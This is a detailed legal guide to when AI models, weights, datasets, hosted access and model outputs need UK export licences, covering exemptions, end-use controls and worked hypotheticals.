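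A large collection of a model's answers might itself be controlled technology. In distillation, developers send a model many prompts and use its answers to train their own model. This does not transfer the original weights, because the new weights come from separate training. However, while one answer that identifies a submarine is unlikely to be technology required for developing a classifier, half a million labelled recordings might be, in the same way as the Bristol company's dataset. A provider could therefore reasonably limit bulk use of a military model, even if it considers ordinary hosted use to be outside the controls.

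### How has the United States treated hosted access?

For most of the time that companies have sold software over the internet, American officials treated its use as a service. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (2009), which administers dual-use export controls, advised that providing computing capacity was not an export, because the provider did not ship or transmit anything controlled to the user. Sending the customer controlled software or instructions could still be an export. The provider would also need a licence if it knew its service would directly assist certain missile, chemical or biological weapons activities.

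The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) applied the same approach to finished applications. The foreign user sends data to an American server and gets processed data back. The bureau concluded that this might involve an export of technology but not of software, which is close to ECJU's treatment of Company H. No licence was needed even when foreign governments used certain restricted encryption programs in this way. According to Mayer Brown, companies widely relied on these two opinions and another from 2011.

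The Commerce Department departed from this approach on 12 June 2026. Its letter to Anthropic required a licence before the company gave any foreign national access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement covered even foreign nationals who were in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Anthropic could not reliably separate its users by nationality, so it turned off both models for everyone.

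*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) distinguishes three things the US government might have wanted to control: the weights, dangerous answers, and any use of the running model. The weights fit export law best, but ordinary users never receive them. Some answers might count as technology, but that does not obviously justify blocking the rest. Controlling any use of the running model was the hardest to reconcile with past practice. The House of Representatives had passed a bill in January 2026 to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests many legislators thought existing law did not cover it.

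Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers whether the possibility of distillation makes access to a model an export. The US government might argue that a user who can copy a model's abilities through its answers has, in effect, received the model. The essay replies that American law does not treat giving compiled software to a foreign national in the US as a deemed export, even though a skilled person can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation should not make access to a model an export.

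No court decided the point. Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada who had lost access to Fable, sued on 23 June and asked a judge to set the order aside. Three days later, the Commerce Department exempted a list of approved organisations from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, as reported in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Mayer Brown says the exemption also covered the foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic, but did not extend to Fable 5.

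On 30 June the department lifted the restrictions on both models, according to Miller (2026) in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. The controls had lasted 18 days. Legion then dropped its case, according to its lawyers' firm, Spencer Fane, in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026).

None of this settles UK law. The American dispute was largely about whether access was a "release" of technology to a foreign national, a concept that neither the Order nor the Regulation uses. UK ministers can also tell a company that it needs a licence for an unlisted dual-use item, but under the Regulation that requirement applies to an "export". If they used this power to send a similar letter to a British developer, they would still have to show that hosted access is an export.

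### What would a London developer need a licence for?

Suppose a security company in London has a model that generates software for breaking into computer networks, and has concluded that the model falls under 4D004 in Annex I. The company runs the model on its own servers in London and stores the encrypted weights in Finland. It employs an engineer in California, uses an administrator in India and serves customers in Brazil.

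On ECJU's approach, storing the weights in Finland needs no licence if only staff in London can decrypt them. The company should still check EU and Finnish law, because bringing the files back could require permission there.

The engineer in California needs to open the weights to improve the model, so the company needs a licence covering the United States. It should have the licence before it activates the engineer's account, even if the engineer is British and will not download anything. The company may not need an individual licence. According to Baker McKenzie's *UK introduces new Open General Export Licence for dual-use items*, ECJU introduced an open general licence for dual-use items in June 2026 that covers the United States. The company can use it if the model and the transfer meet the conditions.

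The administrator in India keeps the storage system working but has no decryption key and cannot change who has access, so the company does not need a licence for this work. It would need a licence for India before letting the administrator reset the engineers' accounts overnight if a reset account can open the weights. It makes no difference whether the administrator works for the London company or a cloud provider.

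The customers in Brazil use the model through a website to test their networks, but they cannot download the weights or the program that runs them. The better reading of the Regulation is that the company needs no licence to give them this access. That reading depends heavily on Company H, so it would be sensible to describe the service to ECJU and ask for its written view before selling access. If the model were on the military list instead, the company would have a stronger case, because the Order does not mention making software available.

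The company needs to check the answers separately. If the model finds a flaw in a customer's own network and explains how an attacker could use it, the explanation probably falls within the carve-out for vulnerability disclosure, because the customer is responsible for fixing the flaw. If another customer asks for a general method of hiding malware from antivirus programs, a detailed answer could be technology for developing intrusion software under 4E001. The company would then need either a licence to send that answer to Brazil or a filter that stops the model from giving it.

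## Does publishing a model or its data take it outside the controls?

Publishing a model or its data usually takes it outside the controls, because most of the list-based controls stop applying to a file once anyone can obtain it and pass it on. This matters most for open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights. But the exemption has gaps, particularly for military software, and it is unclear whether a developer needs a licence to publish.

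### Which exemptions apply to which items?

Article 18(1) of *The Export Control Order 2008* contains the exemptions for the military list and the UK's own dual-use list. It permits a transfer of technology in any of these cases:

- The technology is in the public domain.
- It is the minimum required to install, operate, maintain or repair goods or software that are on neither list.
- It is the minimum required for a patent application.
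- The transfer takes place in the course of basic scientific research.

Article 18(1) exempts technology but not software. Read literally, it leaves a compiled military program controlled even after its owner puts it on a public website. Source code is different because the military list places it in ML22, the technology entry. Published military weights would therefore be exempt only if they are technology. The Leeds company that wanted to email new weights for its explosives scanner would have hoped to class them as software, but a company publishing military weights would prefer to class them as technology.

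Article 18(1) also covers only transfers, a term that excludes the export of physical objects. Sending a memory stick of published military technology by post is an export of goods, so the exemption does not literally apply. In its night-vision manual example, however, ECJU applies the exemption to printed copies sent by post.

The exemptions for dual-use items in Annex I are in notes at the front of the Annex, which the UK government's control list reproduces. The General Technology Note and the General Software Note apply to categories 1 to 9. Category 0, which covers nuclear items, has its own, narrower notes.

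| Item | In the public domain | Basic scientific research | Minimum for a patent application | On general retail sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military technology | Exempt | Exempt under Article 18, but not in ECJU's view | Exempt | Not exempt |
| Schedule 3 technology | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt | Not exempt |
| Military and Schedule 3 software | Not exempt | Not exempt | Not exempt | Not exempt |
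| Annex I technology, categories 1 to 9 | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt | Not exempt |
| Annex I software, categories 1 to 9 | Exempt | Not exempt | Not exempt | Exempt, except information-security software |
| Annex I nuclear technology | Exempt | Exempt | Not exempt | Not exempt |
| Annex I nuclear software | Not exempt | Not exempt | Not exempt | Not exempt |

The Nuclear Software Note exempts only the minimum compiled code needed to install, run or repair items whose export the government has already authorised. Publishing an AI program that falls within category 0 therefore does not remove the control.

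Some universities describe the exemptions more narrowly than the legislation does. Imperial College London tells its researchers that they cannot claim an exemption for any military item, and the University of Liverpool's *Exemptions for the academic community* limits the exemptions to dual-use software and technology. These are cautious internal policies. Article 18 also covers military technology, and ECJU's night-vision example depends on that coverage.

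### How far does the patent exemption go?

The patent exemption lets an inventor send a foreign patent office or attorney the minimum information the application needs. A company could describe a new training method in enough detail to support its patent claims, but sending the whole training dataset would probably exceed that minimum.

Most patent specifications are eventually published, which normally puts them in the public domain. After that, only the company's unpublished know-how could still need an export licence. Azman gives a hypothetical example in which a company patents a heat-resistant alloy that its AI model designed, and writes that disclosing the specification abroad without a licence would breach export law. That could be true before publication, but normally not afterwards. The exception is an invention under a secrecy direction, an order under the Patents Act 1977 that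 forbids publication on national security grounds. According to Azman, these directions do not yet extend to AI models or datasets.

### What counts as generally available software?

The General Software Note exempts from control software that the public can buy from stock, without restriction, in a shop, by post, by phone or online. The user must also be able to install it without substantial further help from the supplier.

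Suppose the Cardiff drone company sells its steering software as a download for other manufacturers' aircraft, and the software falls within category 9. If anyone can buy the download and install it, the software is exempt. The company loses the exemption if its engineers have to adapt the software to each aircraft. It probably also loses the exemption if it vets its customers, because the sale is then no longer "without restriction".

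The retail exemption does not cover information-security software, so a code-breaking model under 5D002 stays controlled even when a company sells it off the shelf. The public-domain exemption has no such exclusion, so the same model would be exempt if the company gave it away to everyone.

The retail exemption does not exempt technology either. If the Cardiff company's weights count as technology, the company would have to argue that a product on sale to everyone is in the public domain. The law firm Fieldfisher accepts this for books and subscription journals that anyone can buy. It is harder to argue for software that needs a key from its maker, because ECJU excludes from the public domain anything people must obtain from a supplier who controls the supply.

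### Which open-weight releases are in the public domain?

Under both the Order and Annex I, material is in the public domain if people can pass it on without restrictions other than those that arise only from copyright. In *Exporting military or dual-use technology*, ECJU adds that material is not in the public domain if a supplier controls its supply, if only certain people can obtain it (for example, with a password), or if it has a government security classification.

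A model that anyone can download and republish passes all these tests. But the exemption covers only what the developer has published. If the developer releases the weights but keeps the training data and engineering notes, the data and notes remain subject to the control list, as does a later fine-tuned version. A free chatbot is not in the public domain either, because its users cannot obtain the weights.

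ECJU wrote in 2021 that companies were unlikely, for commercial reasons, to put controlled technology on freely available sites. This assumption is weaker for AI because some companies give away weights that were very expensive to produce.

Many websites ask people to create an account before they download a model. Imperial College London treats anything that "needs to be registered for" as outside the public domain, and the University of Cambridge's *Exemptions* takes the same position. The legislation can be read differently, because a site that accepts everyone automatically and lets them republish the file does not restrict further dissemination. ECJU mentions passwords as a way of limiting access to "certain persons", but an account open to all does not limit access in that way. A developer with a controlled model can avoid the dispute by not requiring registration.

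A model is not in the public domain if its developer decides who may have the weights, even if the developer approves almost everyone who applies. A developer that checks applicants may therefore need a licence to send controlled weights abroad, even though it might not need one if it released the same weights to everyone.

A licence that bans redistribution seems to impose the kind of restriction that the definition of "in the public domain" rules out. The developer could reply that copyright already stops people from copying the file without permission, so the ban adds nothing. That reply depends on copyright protecting the file, so it is more convincing for source code than for weights, which are numbers produced by a training process. If copyright does not protect the weights, the ban comes from contract alone and keeps them out of the public domain. The same problem arises with a dataset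 whose owner relies on confidentiality or on database right, a separate form of protection for collections of data.

A ban on certain uses, such as surveillance, is less of an obstacle to a model being in the public domain, because it does not stop anyone from passing the model on. But some licences also require each recipient to impose the same ban on the next, which is a condition on dissemination, although everyone can still obtain the model. Such a model is probably in the public domain, but ECJU's guidance does not discuss licences of this kind.

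If an approved user breaks the terms and posts the weights on a public website, anyone can download them, but those who do have no permission to share them further. ECJU does not count material as in the public domain if someone published it in breach of a statutory prohibition. That exclusion would cover classified files but not an ordinary breach of contract. A developer should not treat a leak as permission to email its own copy abroad.

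### Can a developer share a model before its release?

Under ECJU's guidance on technology, planning to publish something does not make it exempt. Sharing it for peer review, for example, needs a licence if that sends controlled technology abroad. According to WorldECR (2024), ECJU repeated this more explicitly in its guidance for academics on 2 August 2024, stating that controlled research sent overseas for review or publication needs a licence until the work is public.

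Suppose the Oxford company has an adapter that helps a model design enzymes against nerve agents. On Monday, it sends a copy to its Canadian partner for testing. If the adapter is on the military list, the company needs a licence for that transfer, even if it plans to publish the adapter on Friday. The same applies to a private repository that outside testers can open, and to a draft paper that contains controlled details.

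Who needs the export licence for a controlled paper can depend on where the journal is based. According to the University of Cambridge's *Publications and export controls*, researchers are responsible for the licence if they submit controlled work to a publisher outside the UK, including by uploading it to a server for the publisher to collect. If the journal is in the UK, the researcher should warn it that the work is controlled, and the journal then usually becomes the exporter if it sends the manuscript to reviewers abroad.

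### Does the first public upload need a licence?

Suppose a laboratory in Glasgow has trained a model on experiments with one dangerous virus, and the model's weights are controlled technology under 1E001 in Annex I. Nobody outside the laboratory has a copy, and the laboratory wants to put the weights on a public website for anyone to download. None of ECJU's case studies covers this situation.

There are good arguments that the upload needs a licence. Annex I defines the public domain as material that "has been made available" without restriction, and these weights have not been. Under the Regulation, making technology available electronically to people abroad is an export, so the upload exports the weights at the same moment as it makes them public, and the laboratory would be relying on an exemption it did not have beforehand. *Export controls applying to academic research* also requires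 a licence for sending controlled research overseas "for the purpose of peer review or publication".

The purpose of the controls supports the same conclusion. The laboratory needs a licence to email the weights to one colleague in Toronto, so it would be strange if it could avoid that requirement by publishing them for everyone, including the people the controls are meant to stop.

The opposing argument is that the Glasgow weights are already public before any transfer abroad happens. Under ECJU's approach to servers, the transfer happens when someone abroad opens or downloads the file. ECJU's sentence about publication may refer only to sending a manuscript to a foreign publisher, who holds it privately for a while. The licensing system also seems unable to handle a public release, since ECJU expects exporters to know where their recipients are.

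Section 8 of the *Export Control Act 2002* gives this side some support. It protects publication from unnecessary interference, so an order that does not clearly mention publication should be read, where possible, as not restricting it. However, ministers can declare interference necessary in a single sentence, as the Secretary of State did in the preamble to the *Export Control (Amendment) Order 2022*, which states that if the order regulates any activity protected by section 8, this is necessary. Section 8 also limits only orders made under the Act, so it is much less help with the Regulation, which began as EU law.

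Some advisers accept that publishing needs no licence. Fieldfisher writes that publication is not controlled unless something else restricts it, such as a contract or a security classification. The University of Cambridge agrees, reasoning that the author is placing the technology in the public domain. It lets researchers put controlled software or algorithms on the code-sharing site GitHub if anyone can download them and this is customary in their discipline. Machine-learning researchers would often meet the condition about custom, but neither the Order nor Annex I includes such a test, so a commercial developer gains little from meeting it.

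Cambridge says researchers must not use a public page to get controlled software to particular colleagues abroad without a licence, and Imperial College London warns that publishing to evade the controls might be a criminal offence. Cambridge also exempts a preprint only if it becomes public immediately, without first going to a third party outside the UK. That could rule out a website whose overseas staff check each submission before it appears.

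The answer probably depends on which instrument applies. For military technology, the better reading is that an immediate public release needs no licence, because the Order requires a transmission and does not mention making technology available, and section 8 supports a narrow reading. The wording of the Regulation gives the government a stronger case. ECJU is unlikely to pursue an ordinary scientific paper, because *Export controls applying to academic research* disclaims any aim of vetting publications. The Glasgow laboratory should not assume the same tolerance for weights that help people grow a dangerous virus, and should ask ECJU for a written answer before uploading them.

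Military software is treated less favourably because Article 18(1) exempts only technology. The owner of a compiled torpedo program therefore cannot rely on the exemption before or after uploading the program.

### Can a model built from public data be controlled?

Training a model only on published papers does not make the model exempt. Azman says this too, and is right about the main point. The exemption depends on whether the information being transferred is public, not on where it came from. A chemist who reads 500 published papers and works out a new way to make a controlled material has produced unpublished technology, and the same applies if a model generates the method from those papers.

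Azman's example is less convincing because it is hypothetical and combines two items that need separate answers. In it, a research consortium trains a language model on public papers and patents about materials, and the model identifies a composite that can withstand temperatures above those of rocket exhaust. ECJU intervenes when the consortium tries to license the model to a foreign aerospace company.

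The composite design is new and unpublished, so the public-domain exemption does not apply. But it needs a licence only if it is technology required for something on the control list. Resistance to high temperatures does not make the design controlled unless an entry covers the material or its use.

The weights are also unpublished, but the design does not prove that they are controlled. Azman relies on the model's ability to design military-grade materials, but that is not the test in most entries. A general materials model that produced one striking design among thousands may well fall outside those entries. The consortium might need a licence to email the design to the aerospace company but not to send the model.

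The result is different if a model only repeats its training data. Suppose a model can reproduce a missile manual that has been lawfully available in libraries for years. If the manual's contents are the only reason for treating the weights as controlled, the exemption should apply, because the information is public even when it is stored in the weights. If the manual was confidential, the exemption does not apply.

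A dataset can contain both public and non-public information. An analyst might collect 50,000 public photographs of armoured vehicles and label each with the vehicle's model, armour and weak points. The labels are not public just because the photographs are. If the labels contain controlled technology, the analyst needs a licence to send them abroad until the dataset is published.

### When is AI work basic scientific research?

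Article 18 defines basic scientific research as work done "principally to acquire new knowledge of the fundamental principles" behind phenomena or observable facts, and not primarily directed towards a specific practical aim. The exemption for this research applies before publication, so a researcher whose work qualifies can send a draft abroad for review without a licence.

ECJU interprets the definition strictly. *Export controls applying to academic research* requires that the work be "solely" to add to human knowledge, although the word in the definition is "principally". It also excludes work that addresses a specific technical problem. ECJU's example of research that qualifies is the study of metals' electrical resistance at low temperatures to understand their electronic structure.

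The closest equivalent in AI might be a mathematical study of why large networks can learn patterns that small ones miss. Training a network to pick out small drones in radar data is applied work, even if the researchers are academics and intend to publish everything. Much AI research falls between these examples, because researchers often test a general idea by trying to improve performance on a practical task. In those cases, the project's main purpose matters more than which department runs it.

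ECJU and the universities use several indicators:

- **Readiness.** Technology readiness levels run from 1, where researchers have observed basic principles, to 9, where a system works in practice. ECJU and the University of Liverpool treat levels 1 to 3 as more likely to be basic research.
- **Output.** ECJU counts it in a project's favour if the only intended result is an article in a peer-reviewed journal.
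- **Funding.** Fieldfisher contrasts work for a research council on fundamental phenomena with work for a commercial sponsor that has a practical purpose. Imperial and Liverpool say that collaborations with companies usually fall outside the exemption.
- **Level of study.** ECJU expects undergraduate teaching and most taught master's degrees to use public material. It regards doctoral research in controlled areas as typically applied.

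The readiness scale is a poor substitute for the definition, since level 3 already involves testing whether a particular application could work. The University of Manchester's *What can be exempt from export controls?* reports that the government was no longer satisfied with treating a low readiness level as basic research, and that universities were discussing both this exemption and the public-domain one with officials. A research group should therefore record why its work meets the definition, not just its readiness level.

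ECJU also says that the exemption never covers military technology, because anything on the military list has a specific application by definition. Article 18 contains no such exclusion and expressly applies the exemption to the military ban in Article 3. The disagreement may matter little in practice, because it is hard to imagine research that is required for a listed weapon but has no practical aim.

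The exemption for basic research covers technology but not software, a limit more likely to affect AI researchers than those in other fields. A physicist doing basic research can send unpublished measurements to a colleague in California, but a computer scientist doing the same kind of research may not be able to send unpublished code in the same way if it is dual-use software under Annex I, because the General Software Note has no research exemption. Publishing the code first would release it from the controls, if the publication itself is lawful.

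### Why can end-use controls override the exemptions?

End-use controls do not depend on the control list, so they can apply to research or patent information that would otherwise be exempt.

The University of Cambridge tells researchers that the exemptions do not apply to WMD end-use controls or sanctions. That is a safe rule, but Article 18(2) preserves the public-domain exemption, for both software and technology, under the WMD controls in Articles 10, 11 and 12 and the military end-use control in Article 12A. It does not preserve the exemptions for basic research or patents, and it does not mention Article 6, which covers exports and electronic transfers for WMD purposes, or Article 19, which covers technical assistance.

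Oddly, the rules can therefore treat handing over a published file in the UK differently from sending it abroad. Suppose the Glasgow laboratory has lawfully published its weights, and a visitor to Glasgow asks for a copy. Article 10 does not prohibit the laboratory from handing over the public file, even if it knows that the visitor wants the weights for a biological weapon abroad. If someone overseas emails to ask for the same file, and the laboratory has grounds to suspect the same purpose, Article 18 does not exempt the transfer from Article 6. Helping either person to use the model could breach Article 19, even though anyone can download it.

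## When does an unlisted model need a licence because of its use?

A model that is not covered by the control list can still need a licence because of who wants it or what they want it for. Three sets of end-use controls can impose this requirement. The WMD controls concern chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and the missiles that deliver them. The military controls mainly concern countries under an arms embargo, and the sanctions controls concern goods that a buyer might pass on to a sanctioned country.

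The table shows how they apply to an exporter in Great Britain. "Informed" means the government has told the exporter about the use or user.

| Provision | What the exporter knows | Where the item or help is going | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 4(1) of the Regulation (WMD) | Informed; an exporter who is only aware must notify the government | Any country outside the UK | Physical or electronic |
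| Article 6 of the Order (WMD) | Has grounds for suspecting | Any country outside the UK | Physical or electronic |
| Article 10 of the Order (WMD) | Informed or aware, and also knows or has been told of possible use abroad | Someone in the UK | Any |
| Article 11 of the Order (WMD) | Informed or aware | From one foreign country to another, or to the UK for use elsewhere (UK persons only) | Any |
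| Article 12 of the Order (WMD) | Informed or aware | Any country outside the UK | Non-electronic |
| Article 19 of the Order (WMD) | Informed or aware | A person or place outside the UK | Technical assistance |
| Article 4(2) of the Regulation (military) | Informed; an exporter who is only aware must notify the government | A country under an arms embargo, or anywhere if such a country is the buyer | Physical or electronic |
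| Article 4(3) of the Regulation (parts for illegally exported military items) | Informed; an exporter who is only aware must notify the government | Any country outside the UK | Physical or electronic |
| Article 12A of the Order (military) | Informed | Any country outside the UK, if the user belongs to or acts for an embargoed country's forces | Physical or electronic |
| Sanctions end-use controls | Informed | A country that is not itself under sanctions | Goods, and technology related to their export |

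### How much does the exporter have to know?

The government "informs" an exporter by telling them that an item is or may be intended for a controlled use. From then on the exporter needs a licence, even if they think the government is wrong. Under the military controls, this most often happens when the exporter has applied for a licence or when customs officers have stopped a shipment and asked ECJU for advice, according to ECJU's guidance *Military end-use controls*, updated in May 2026. Weights sent by email do not go through customs, so the second route is of little use for AI models.

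Neither *The Export Control Order 2008* nor the Regulation defines "aware", which in ordinary English means having actual knowledge. Under Article 4(4) of the Regulation, an exporter who is aware of a controlled use must notify the Secretary of State, who then decides whether to require a licence. Articles 10, 11, 12 and 19 of the Order are stricter, because awareness is enough to make acting without a licence unlawful.

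"Grounds for suspecting" is the lowest threshold. Under Article 6, an exporter with such grounds must not send the item unless they have made "all reasonable enquiries" and are satisfied that nobody will use it for WMD purposes. If the enquiries leave the exporter in doubt, they need a licence. Because the test is whether the exporter has grounds for suspicion, a company that ignored obvious warning signs probably couldn't defend itself by saying it never suspected anything.

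In *End-use controls applying to WMD-related items, including technical help*, ECJU tells people to notify it and apply for a licence whether they know of, suspect or have been informed of a possible WMD use. Article 6 would let someone who only suspects such a use go ahead if their enquiries resolve the doubt. Following ECJU's guidance is safer, because an exporter who relies on their own enquiries may later have to show that they were good enough.

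Article 6 still prevents someone who has notified the government of a WMD purpose from sending the model while they wait for an answer, because anyone who is aware of such a purpose also has grounds for suspecting one.

An AI company's sales team may know a customer's name while the staff who monitor misuse know what the customer has been asking the model. It is unclear when the law would treat the company as aware of something only one employee knows. The two teams should share their concerns before anyone sends the weights.

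### What counts as a WMD purpose?

The Order's definition of "WMD purpose" covers use in connection with almost any stage of a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon, from development to dissemination. It also covers detecting and identifying such weapons, which is often defensive work. A model that helps a foreign fire brigade to identify a nerve agent from sensor readings therefore seems to have a WMD purpose. ECJU says that the controls do not apply when the end-use is by a UK emergency service, but mentions no equivalent exception for foreign ones.

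For missiles, the definition covers only development, production, maintenance and storage. A model that detects incoming missiles would be outside that part of the definition, though the military list might well cover it.

ECJU also warns about indirect help. Its examples include university research that could lead to WMD, civil reactors from which someone might divert nuclear material, and civil space programmes that may also be involved in ballistic missile development. An unlisted model that plans rocket trajectories could raise this concern, depending on the customer and their other work.

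### Which transfers do the WMD controls cover?

Most transfers of a model from Great Britain will be electronic, so Article 4(1) of the Regulation and Article 6 of the Order matter most. Article 12 deals with non-electronic transfers to another country, such as disclosure by speech. Most non-electronic transfers are probably also exports of goods. A letter containing a printed training recipe might be an exception, if paper does not count as a storage medium.

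Article 10 of *The Export Control Order 2008* can require a licence even for a transfer within the UK. For example, a developer in London needs a licence to let a visiting researcher copy an unlisted model if the developer knows that the researcher's institute abroad will use it to develop a nerve agent. This applies whether the researcher receives the files by email or on a memory stick.

Article 11 applies to UK persons, including British nationals and companies incorporated in the UK. ECJU confirms that dual nationals count. A British engineer at a Californian laboratory would therefore need a UK licence to send a model from San Francisco to a foreign weapons programme, even if the model had never been in the UK. The engineer would also have to consider American law.

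Under Article 42N, Article 6 does not apply to transfers from Northern Ireland to the EU customs territory, and *The Export Control (Amendment) Order 2022* (2022) extended this exception to the military control in Article 12A. The EU's end-use rules apply in Northern Ireland instead of the Regulation's.

### When is help with a model "technical assistance"?

Under Article 19, a person in the UK needs a licence to give technical assistance to a person or place abroad if they are aware, or the government has informed them, that the assistance relates to something intended for WMD purposes. The same applies to a UK person who gives the assistance from one foreign country to another. The government's guidance *UK strategic export controls* counts instructions, training, working knowledge and consulting services as technical assistance.

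The help can relate to "anything", so it doesn't matter who made the model or whether it is on the control list. A consultant in Leeds who fixes a foreign weapons laboratory's training code over a video call could breach Article 19 of *The Export Control Order 2008* without supplying any software. The article also covers agreeing to help and arranging for someone else to do it.

The Order's controls on technical assistance could apply to hosted models even though, on the better reading of the law, a customer who uses a model through a website does not receive the model itself. The Order's definition of technical assistance ends with "any other technical service", and running a model for a laboratory that is known to make biological weapons could be such a service. One could argue that it is not, because the definition refers to "technical support", which suggests people helping a customer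 rather than an automatic website. ECJU's WMD guidance does not discuss the point. A provider that knew about the weapons would take a serious risk by relying on the narrower reading.

### How do the military end-use controls work?

Article 4(2) of the Regulation applies when the buyer's country or the destination is under an arms embargo and the item has a "military end-use". The Regulation defines this as one of three things:

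- Incorporation into an item on the military list.
- Use of production, test or analytical equipment, or components for it, to develop, produce or maintain such an item.
- Use of unfinished products in a plant that makes such items.

The first is the most relevant to AI. It fits a general vision model that an army installs in a reconnaissance drone fairly well. The other two are about factories and workshops. A model that schedules repairs to an army's tanks is hard to fit into any of the three, because nobody installs it in a tank and it is not itself equipment.

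Article 4(3) is narrower but applies to every destination. It covers parts and components for military items already exported from the UK without a licence or in breach of one. New software for an illegally exported drone might count as a component, though the word more naturally describes hardware.

The 2022 amendment added Article 12A to the Order without changing these rules. The older control still applies separately, as Baker McKenzie's *UK introduces changes to the Export Control Order 2008* (2022) points out. The new control depends on who will use the item, so the government does not have to show that the item will become part of a weapon. It covers an embargoed country's armed forces, paramilitaries, police, and security and intelligence services. It also covers anyone who buys, researches, develops, produces or uses dual-use items on their behalf, which could include a private AI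 company or a university.

Article 12A also applies when the item's first destination is not under an embargo. In one of ECJU's examples, a company sells underwater survey equipment to a distributor in a third country, and the distributor could install it on a vessel belonging to an embargoed country's navy. An AI company that sells through a reseller could face the same problem.

Article 12A is narrower than the older control in one respect, because it applies only once the government has informed the exporter. An exporter who merely knows that a foreign police force will use a model has no duty under Article 12A to report it. ECJU still advises such exporters to consult its End-User Advisory Service and consider applying for a licence. The service gives a view on a named overseas organisation, but does not consider the item or its purpose. ECJU says a warning from the service may be relevant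 to whether an exporter is "aware" of a military end-use, although the warning is not a formal notice.

Software and technology that the public can buy from stock and install without much help are exempt, as is material in the public domain. ECJU says it will use Article 12A only where the export could have a "relevant consequence", such as a threat to national security, internal repression or a breach of human rights. That test comes from the Schedule to the *Export Control Act 2002* and does not appear in Article 12A.

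ECJU's list of the items most commonly subject to Article 12A includes biotechnology, quantum computing and semiconductor design equipment, but not AI. The list reflects licensing since 2022 and does not limit the control, which can apply to any software. In one of ECJU's examples, a British academic exchanges research on civil vehicle technology with a colleague in an embargoed country, who is also exploring military uses for such technology. The academic needs a licence if the government gives notice that one is required. An AI researcher studying how driverless cars recognise obstacles could easily be in the same situation.

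### Does the control cover China?

China, Hong Kong and Macao have been embargoed destinations for these purposes since 19 May 2022, when an amendment added them to Part 2 of Schedule 4 to the Order. The Regulation relies on the same Schedule, so the amendment brought China within Article 4(2) as well as Article 12A. ECJU's *NTE 2021/14* (2021) described China's earlier absence as an "anomaly", caused by the way the EU imposed its arms embargo in 1989 and by the drafting of the legislation.

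It did not turn the UK's partial arms embargo on China into a full one, as ECJU's *NTE 2022/17* (2022) confirms. A company can still send an unlisted model to a hospital in Shanghai without a licence if there is no controlled end-use. It should look more carefully at a Shanghai university that does research for the army.

In May 2026 there were 17 embargoed destinations, including Russia, Iran, Myanmar and Venezuela. Exporters should check the current list, because the regulations due to take effect on 1 December 2026 also amend Schedule 4.

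Azman's statement that Great Britain has no general military catch-all is correct if "general" means worldwide. A company can send an unlisted model to the Brazilian army without a licence if it has not adapted the model for military use and knows of no other controlled purpose. But the statement could mislead someone dealing with China or another embargoed country, where Articles 4(2) and 12A can both catch unlisted items. The Northern Ireland business guide *Export controls* calls Article 12A "a catch-all control".

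### Do the sanctions end-use controls cover an emailed model?

The newest controls, in SI 2026/443, took effect on 13 May 2026, according to Osborne Clarke's *Sanctions and export control* (2026). They are meant to stop buyers in third countries from passing sanctioned goods on to places such as Russia. Previously, officials who suspected this could warn the exporter, but the exporter could still go ahead. Now an exporter who receives a written notice must get a licence first, according to the government's guidance *Sanctions End-Use Controls* (2026).

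*UK Introduces Sanctions End-Use Controls* (Benson, Junck and colleagues, 2026) lists 11 sanctions regimes that the controls apply to, including those on Belarus, Iran, North Korea and Russia. The risk can also come from a person "connected" with a sanctioned country, such as a company incorporated there.

The controls cover some intangible transfers, but probably not the sale of a model on its own. The Russian version, which Akin Gump's *UK Introduces Sanctions End‑Use Controls* (2026) reproduces, applies to goods and to "any technology related to the export of the goods". It forbids the exporter to "export" the goods or "transfer" the technology. The use of a separate verb for technology suggests that the controls cover electronic transfers as well as physical shipments.

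Suppose a UK company sells industrial cameras to a distributor in Kazakhstan and emails the model weights that let the cameras recognise faulty parts. If the cameras are subject to the Russia sanctions and the government sends a notice covering both the cameras and the weights, the company needs a licence to email the weights as well as to ship the cameras, assuming that the weights count as technology. Selling the distributor a language model without any goods appears to fall outside this control. All three case studies in the government's guidance involve physical goods.

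The company in Coventry cannot apply for a licence before it receives a notice, because the Office of Trade Sanctions Implementation was not accepting such applications when the guidance appeared. It also cannot safely wait for a notice if it already believes the cameras will end up in Russia, because the ordinary sanctions prohibit indirect supply whether or not the government has sent one.

Those ordinary sanctions can also apply to software sold without any goods. The Russia rules cover "sectoral software and technology", and ECJU's *Notice to exporters 2026/08* (2026) extended a general licence for this category. Anyone supplying an AI product, such as an industrial design tool, to a Russian customer would need to check whether it falls within that category, even if no end-use control applied.

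### What if a suspected weapons buyer wants a protein-design model?

Suppose a company in Norwich has a general protein-design model that is not on the control list. A trading company in Singapore asks for the weights on behalf of a laboratory it refuses to name. The trading company says the laboratory makes enzymes for detergents, but it wants a version that can also predict how toxic a protein is to mammals. It turns down the usual training and offers to pay the full price in advance.

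Several of these facts match warning signs in ECJU's WMD guidance, which include evasive answers about end-use, a customer who declines routine training, unusually generous payment terms and a request for more capability than the stated purpose needs. No single fact proves a biological weapons purpose, but together they probably give the company grounds for suspecting one, in which case Article 6 applies.

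The exporter should ask who the laboratory is, what it makes and why it needs toxicity predictions. If the trading company names an established detergent manufacturer, which confirms the order and explains that it has to test its enzymes for safety, the exporter may be satisfied. If the trading company offers only a signed promise not to make weapons, the suspicion remains, and the exporter must refuse the order or apply for a licence. ECJU tells exporters to consider what the item can do as well as what the customer says about it.

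Article 6 could still apply to the model's answers if the weights stayed in Norwich and users abroad reached the model through a website. Even if hosted use does not transfer the model, each protein design is information that someone could use to produce goods, so it is technology under the Order's broad definition. The server would be sending that technology abroad electronically.

The buyer might instead ask the company to send the weights to an associate in Leeds. Article 10 would not prohibit this on suspicion alone, but ECJU lists a request to use a UK forwarding address as another warning sign. If the company knows that the associate will immediately send the file on to Singapore, a court might treat the two steps as one transfer abroad, to which Article 6 applies.

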